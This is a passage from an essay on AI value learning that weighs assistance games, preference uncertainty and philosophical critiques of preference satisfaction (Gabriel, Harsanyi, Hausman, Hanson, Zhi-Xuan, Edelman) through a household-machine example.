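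Caution matters more when a mistake is serious. Suppose the treatment that removes the need for sleep is worth 10 to Mira if she wants it and −1,000 if she doesn't. Even if the machine is 95% sure she wants it, giving it to her without asking is worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 on average. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes related results in which an uncertain robot generally avoids changing things whose value it doesn't know. A robot with no information about a person's preferences will still act to give her more options.

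This approach can use any of the other kinds of evidence, and it reduces the harm from errors by delaying actions that Mira can't undo. It helps with new situations if there is time to ask, which there may not be in a fire. It also needs a model of how her answers and actions relate to her preferences, so it can have all the faults of the noisy-choice model.

### Preferences the machine never considered

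Russell notes that one of the guarantees for assistance games depends on the "support" of the machine's starting probabilities, meaning the set of preferences to which it gives a nonzero probability. The machine revises each probability by multiplying it by how well that preference explains the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever Mira does.

Suppose the machine considers only two possibilities, that she prefers crisps or that she prefers fruit, and expects her to take the snack she prefers 80% of the time. She actually likes both equally, but she has a sore shoulder and takes whatever is on the lower shelf, which is usually the crisps. At first the machine is 70% sure that she prefers crisps and thinks it worth asking her. After eight evenings of crisps and two of fruit, it is almost certain and no longer thinks so, because it calculates that a question would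 waste her time. More evenings like these would make it even more certain.

A designer could add "something else" to the list, but the machine can't test that entry unless the entry predicts something. If "something else" means that Mira takes each snack half the time, fifty evenings in the same proportions would reduce its probability relative to a preference for crisps by a factor of about 15,000. The machine would then reject the only entry on its list that could include the true explanation.

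Open questions are a better safeguard. If the machine asks "Crisps or fruit?", Mira will probably name one of them. If it asks what would make the evenings easier, she may mention her shoulder. To benefit from that answer, the machine must be able to add a preference its designer never listed, and must keep asking occasionally even when it calculates that asking isn't worthwhile.

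## Whether satisfying preferences is enough for ethics

Even if the household machine overcomes all these difficulties and knows exactly what Mira prefers, it isn't obvious that it should satisfy her preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel writes that it is "simply not clear" why revealed preferences should have any authority over what a machine does. Satisfying them may promote something like happiness or autonomy, but he calls them a very weak proxy for either. He bases his objection on the distinction between facts and values. What people choose is a fact about them, and nobody can work out what a machine ought to do from such facts alone, because people can choose wrongly.

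This argument applies to any target that a machine learns by observation, not only to preferences. Gabriel also describes three kinds of preference that a machine might have good reason not to satisfy, even if it identified them perfectly.

### Harm, interference and low expectations

People sometimes prefer what harms them. They may not know about the harm, be addicted, care far too little about the future, or want to hurt themselves. Ignorance is the least troublesome cause here, because a machine that infers preferences correctly already allows for false beliefs. It would detect that Mira avoids fruit only because she wrongly blames it for her rash. Someone who wants the harm is a harder case, because the machine can infer the preference correctly and still harm the person by satisfying it. For example, a man with a painful illness might believe he deserves to suffer and tell his machine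 to stop ordering painkillers.

People also have preferences about how others live. A man may want the two women next door to stop living together, and a machine that aims only to satisfy him has no reason to leave them alone. Some preferences are plainly malicious. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic experiments, including "money burning" games, which show that some people are willing to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. If people pay to do something, they usually want to do it. A machine that satisfied these players' preferences would help them do more harm.

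Finally, preferences adapt to hardship. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that a person who has had few opportunities and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone brought up in better circumstances. Suppose Mira's neighbour Rosa grew up very poor. She now has a comfortable pension but still keeps her flat cold. She knows what heating costs and doesn't secretly long for a warm flat, because she learned long ago not to want one. A machine that follows her choices will leave the heating off. But someone who simply enjoys a frugal life could leave the same record of choices. Gabriel adds that a machine acting on such preferences could entrench discrimination, because people who have been deprived may ask for less than others do.

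### Correcting preferences with better information

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi keeps preferences as the standard but replaces actual preferences with *informed preferences*, the ones a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, which resembles Fred's box, Ron wants medicine B for his pneumonia, but his informed preference is for medicine A, the one that works against his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi also disregards preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsion to keep washing one's hands or a taste somebody pretends to have because it is fashionable.

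Harsanyi thought that judging a person's interests by any other standard would impose someone else's values on them. Suppose Peter could become a good mathematician or a good historian, and chooses history. An observer might fairly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of finding a job. But Harsanyi saw no rational basis for telling Peter that mathematics is simply the more valuable pursuit if Peter does not want to choose on those grounds.

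This account deals well with some kinds of self-harm. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and seeks medical help, Harsanyi counts quitting as his informed preference, even if he seldom resists the urge. Harsanyi would also accept a considered decision to continue. He mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather be in torment than unable to think clearly. But the man who believes he deserves to suffer makes the same choice as Freud, and he may have considered the facts just as carefully. Gabriel takes from David Hume the general point that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, including harming themselves or others.

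Harsanyi might reply that this man's preference is a symptom of illness and therefore spurious. He says something similar about John Rawls's imaginary man who spends all his time counting blades of grass, arguing that the more pointless a behaviour looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. That is often true, but it relies on an observer's judgment of what is pointless, and Harsanyi wouldn't let an observer judge Peter's career that way.

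Better information doesn't remove malice either, so Harsanyi dealt with it separately. When he adds up people's preferences to find what is best for society, he leaves out their "external preferences", which concern what happens to other people. In a 1977 essay he had listed sadism, envy, resentment and malice among the preferences to exclude. This protects the women next door when everyone's preferences are added up, but not when a machine serves only their neighbour. To protect them from that machine, Harsanyi needs another standard he accepts, which is other people's interests as defined by the norms of morality. So even on his view, ethics requires more than satisfying one person's informed preferences.

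Harsanyi accepts that informed preferences can't be observed directly, and suggests two ways to infer them. A machine can reason from what a person already wants, as with Ron, who wants to get well. Or it can look at what knowledgeable people value. If most of them get a lot of satisfaction from something, a person who shows no interest in it would probably want it too if she knew more. The second method would lead a machine to turn on Rosa's heating, but also the heating of someone who is frugal by choice, unless the machine had another way to tell them apart.

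Besides a person's choices, the machine therefore needs facts about medicine and heating, knowledge of other people's preferences, and a judgement about which preferences are genuine. Harsanyi adds that a person's informed preferences depend on who is judging the facts. Ron thinks he has the facts right, so by his own judgement his informed preference is for B. A machine would rely on its own beliefs, and if it were wrong about the pneumonia, it would overrule a patient who was right. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to such fixes because the preferences themselves don't settle what counts as full information, which is also why critics object to extrapolation.

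A designer must also decide what the machine may do when it thinks a preference is mistaken. Harsanyi says people are generally free to refuse to help someone harm himself, but may stop him by force only if the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously hurt innocent bystanders. For example, they may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but may not forcibly keep him from drinking. This rule is sensible for a friend but less helpful for a machine that does all of someone's shopping, because the machine's refusal to buy something may be enough to prevent that person from having it.

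### Preferences as evidence of what is good for people

Daniel Hausman, who had urged economists to give up the notion of revealed preference, argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012) that satisfying preferences isn't what makes a person's life go well, even if the preferences are rational and informed. In a well-known example from Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger on a train, learn that she is ill and hope that she recovers. Years later she does, which satisfies your preference, but you never hear of it and your life goes no better as a result.

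Preferences can be evidence of what benefits people without determining it. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that the best reason to respond to people's preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of this kind. For Hausman, the evidence is good when people's preferences concern their own interests, they are well informed, and nothing has distorted their judgement. When preferences aren't good evidence, he sees little reason to satisfy them.

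These conditions exclude all of Gabriel's cases. The man who refuses painkillers isn't trying to benefit himself, the neighbour's preference is about the women's lives, not his own, and hardship has distorted Rosa's idea of what she needs. But the conditions also exclude generous choices. If Mira gives £100 to a hospital abroad, her choice is poor evidence of what benefits her, yet a machine surely has good reason to help her send the money. That reason would have to come from the patients' welfare or from her right to spend her money as she likes. Hausman can accept this, since he thinks rights and justice also matter.

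Hausman (2011), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, argues that economists can use preferences as evidence without adopting a theory of well-being. This seems too optimistic for a machine. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of well-being. To test whether Mira's snack choices are good evidence of what benefits her, a designer would have to compare them with something else, perhaps her health or how satisfied she is a year later. Choosing between those measures requires some view of what well-being includes. On Hausman's account, behaviour still provides much of the evidence, but it no longer sets the standard. Philosophers still dispute whether it should. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of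 Welfare* argues for the view Hausman rejects, that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences.

### Moral choices are choices too

The economist Robin Hanson ties ethics most closely to behaviour. Tyler Cowen, another economist, had written that what people want isn't enough to define the good, since we often have to judge people's preferences by values outside them. Hanson replies in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that these judgements are also choices. Voters who ban a lottery with terrible odds override the players' preferences, but they also act on their own. If people's moral choices are consistent enough, a ranking can describe them, as it can describe consistent purchases, and Hanson thinks this ranking captures all their moral values. If the choices conflict, he treats them as consistent preferences plus avoidable error.

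Mira's record covers more than her choice of snacks. She may return lost wallets and stand up for her neighbours, and a household machine that learned from this would know that she doesn't want it to hurt anyone for her sake. The machine would need some way to tell which of her choices are moral ones. It would also have to separate her preferences from her errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone.

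The reply is much weaker for a user whose moral choices are bad. The man who wants the women next door to separate may think he is upholding decency, and Huckleberry Finn believed he ought to turn in his friend. Hanson expects people with different moral preferences to bargain with one another, but the women have no part in a bargain between their neighbour and his machine. One commenter asked whether people can be wrong about the good even when they deliberate most carefully, and was told that pretty much everyone can be wrong about pretty much anything. If so, the good can't be the same thing as what people's consistent moral choices reveal, because then they couldn't be wrong about it.

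### The norms of a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose that machines should be aligned with the standards appropriate to their role rather than with preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain what a user wants. It helps her understand her options when she faces a hard choice, without steering her. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating her. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm an angry user and refuse to help him hurt someone.

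On this view, a good assistant wouldn't help the neighbour harass the women next door, whatever he wanted, so the machine doesn't have to find a kinder preference hidden in him. The machine could also reasonably tell Rosa that she can easily afford to heat the flat, make it simple for her to try heating it for a week, and leave the decision to her.

The machine would learn these standards from people's judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that chatbot training already works roughly like this. Developers usually ask people which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would like for themselves. The training therefore still relies on people's choices, but as evidence about a standard rather than about their own preferences. The assistant must also learn each user's preferences to help her.

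The judgements can also be as faulty as the preferences they replace. If most of the people who rate answers don't notice that certain images are demeaning, a machine that learns from them will produce those images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They also suggest giving more weight in some cases to the people a harm would affect most, a decision that can't be derived from the ratings.

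Wang also objects that the norms of a role can themselves leave two options incomparable, like the two that faced Sartre's student. One of Wang's examples is the allocation of donated livers. Sending livers further gives patients in different regions more equal access, but the longer journey increases the risk of damage to the organ. Doctors could agree completely that both matter and still have no correct rate at which to trade one for the other.

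A good assistant doesn't pretend to know which of a person's incomparable options is best. That is enough when Mira is choosing, but not when the assistant's own norms conflict. Rosa's machine, for example, should both respect her wishes and protect her health. If she has become too confused to discuss the heating, the machine can't pass the decision back to her, nor can it avoid deciding by leaving the heating off.

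Wang sketches how machines could recognise such cases by using several scoring rules with slightly different weights. For example, a machine might score each option from 0 to 10 on Rosa's wishes and on her health.

| Option | Her wishes | Her health | Total, wishes 40% and health 60% | Total, wishes 60% and health 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating off | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Heating on | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
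| Heating off, slightly warmer blanket | 8 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Heating off, electric blanket | 8 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The two rules disagree about whether to turn on the heating, and they still disagree if the blanket is slightly warmer. That improvement would have broken a tie, so the options aren't tied. If the machine can offer an electric blanket, both rules favour leaving the heating off and the choice is no longer hard. Wang hasn't tested this idea, and somebody would have to decide which weights are acceptable. Recognising that a choice is hard also doesn't resolve it. To resolve it as people do, the machine would have to revise its own objectives, and it isn't clear that designers should want that.

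### What people look for when they choose

Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, looks for a person's values in what she pays attention to before she chooses. Someone who likes to be witty spends a conversation looking for witty things to say, which determines the remarks she can choose from. Edelman calls such a habit an attentional policy, and counts it as a value only if it is more than a means to an end. Many are only means. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and would happily let a machine do it. But someone who is honest with her friends because honesty is part of the kind of friendship she wants wouldn't let a clone be honest for her, even if the friendship brought the same benefits.

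Edelman would count only choices that express a person's values. In his example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job because otherwise her children won't eat. If she looked for many different ways to take responsibility for her family and settled on this one, her choice expresses a value. If she was desperate for any job that paid, it mostly shows how few options she had. This is a good reason not to treat her acceptance as proof that the job suits her. But a machine that ignored her choice altogether would be of little use to Janet, who needs the wages. Edelman also suggests asking people like her whether they wish their situation had been different, which seems better than leaving such choices out.

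The main evidence would come from interviews about what people look for, why, and whether they would delegate it. Purchases and clicks could supplement the interviews, since they may show whether someone shops by price or quality. Edelman admits that interviews demand more introspection and eloquence than choices do, and are much harder to verify. The men who defended photographs they had rejected show how easily people can give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

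*Full-Stack Alignment* builds these ideas into a larger programme. Edelman and colleagues want machines to use "thick" models of value, which represent why a person cares about something and how her values support one another. A ranking shows only that she puts one option above another. The reasons matter most in new situations. Mira's ranking of snacks would not help a machine advise her about the treatment that removes the need for sleep, but knowing that she loves her dreams could.

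They describe a method that some of them have already tried, in which a chatbot interviews people about a difficult case. In one case, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. Some participants first wanted it to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion, but on reflection they cared about things such as whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants also judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers used these judgements to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

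That is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject. It shows that people accepted the method, but not that the method identified values they already held. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations with an AI system it becomes hard to tell what users think from suggestions they merely accept, and the same risk applies to interviews by chatbot.

Machines could learn shared norms more directly from behaviour. Edelman and colleagues cite a method that looks for patterns in a group's behaviour that its members' individual desires don't explain. If everyone at a bus stop would rather board first but they all wait in line, there is probably a norm of queuing. The machine must already know what each person wants, or it might conclude that they enjoy queuing. An oppressive custom would also look like a norm, since people follow it against their own wishes. To tell the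 two apart, Edelman and colleagues turn to theories that require people to be able to justify a norm to one another, but observing behaviour cannot show a machine whether a norm meets that requirement.
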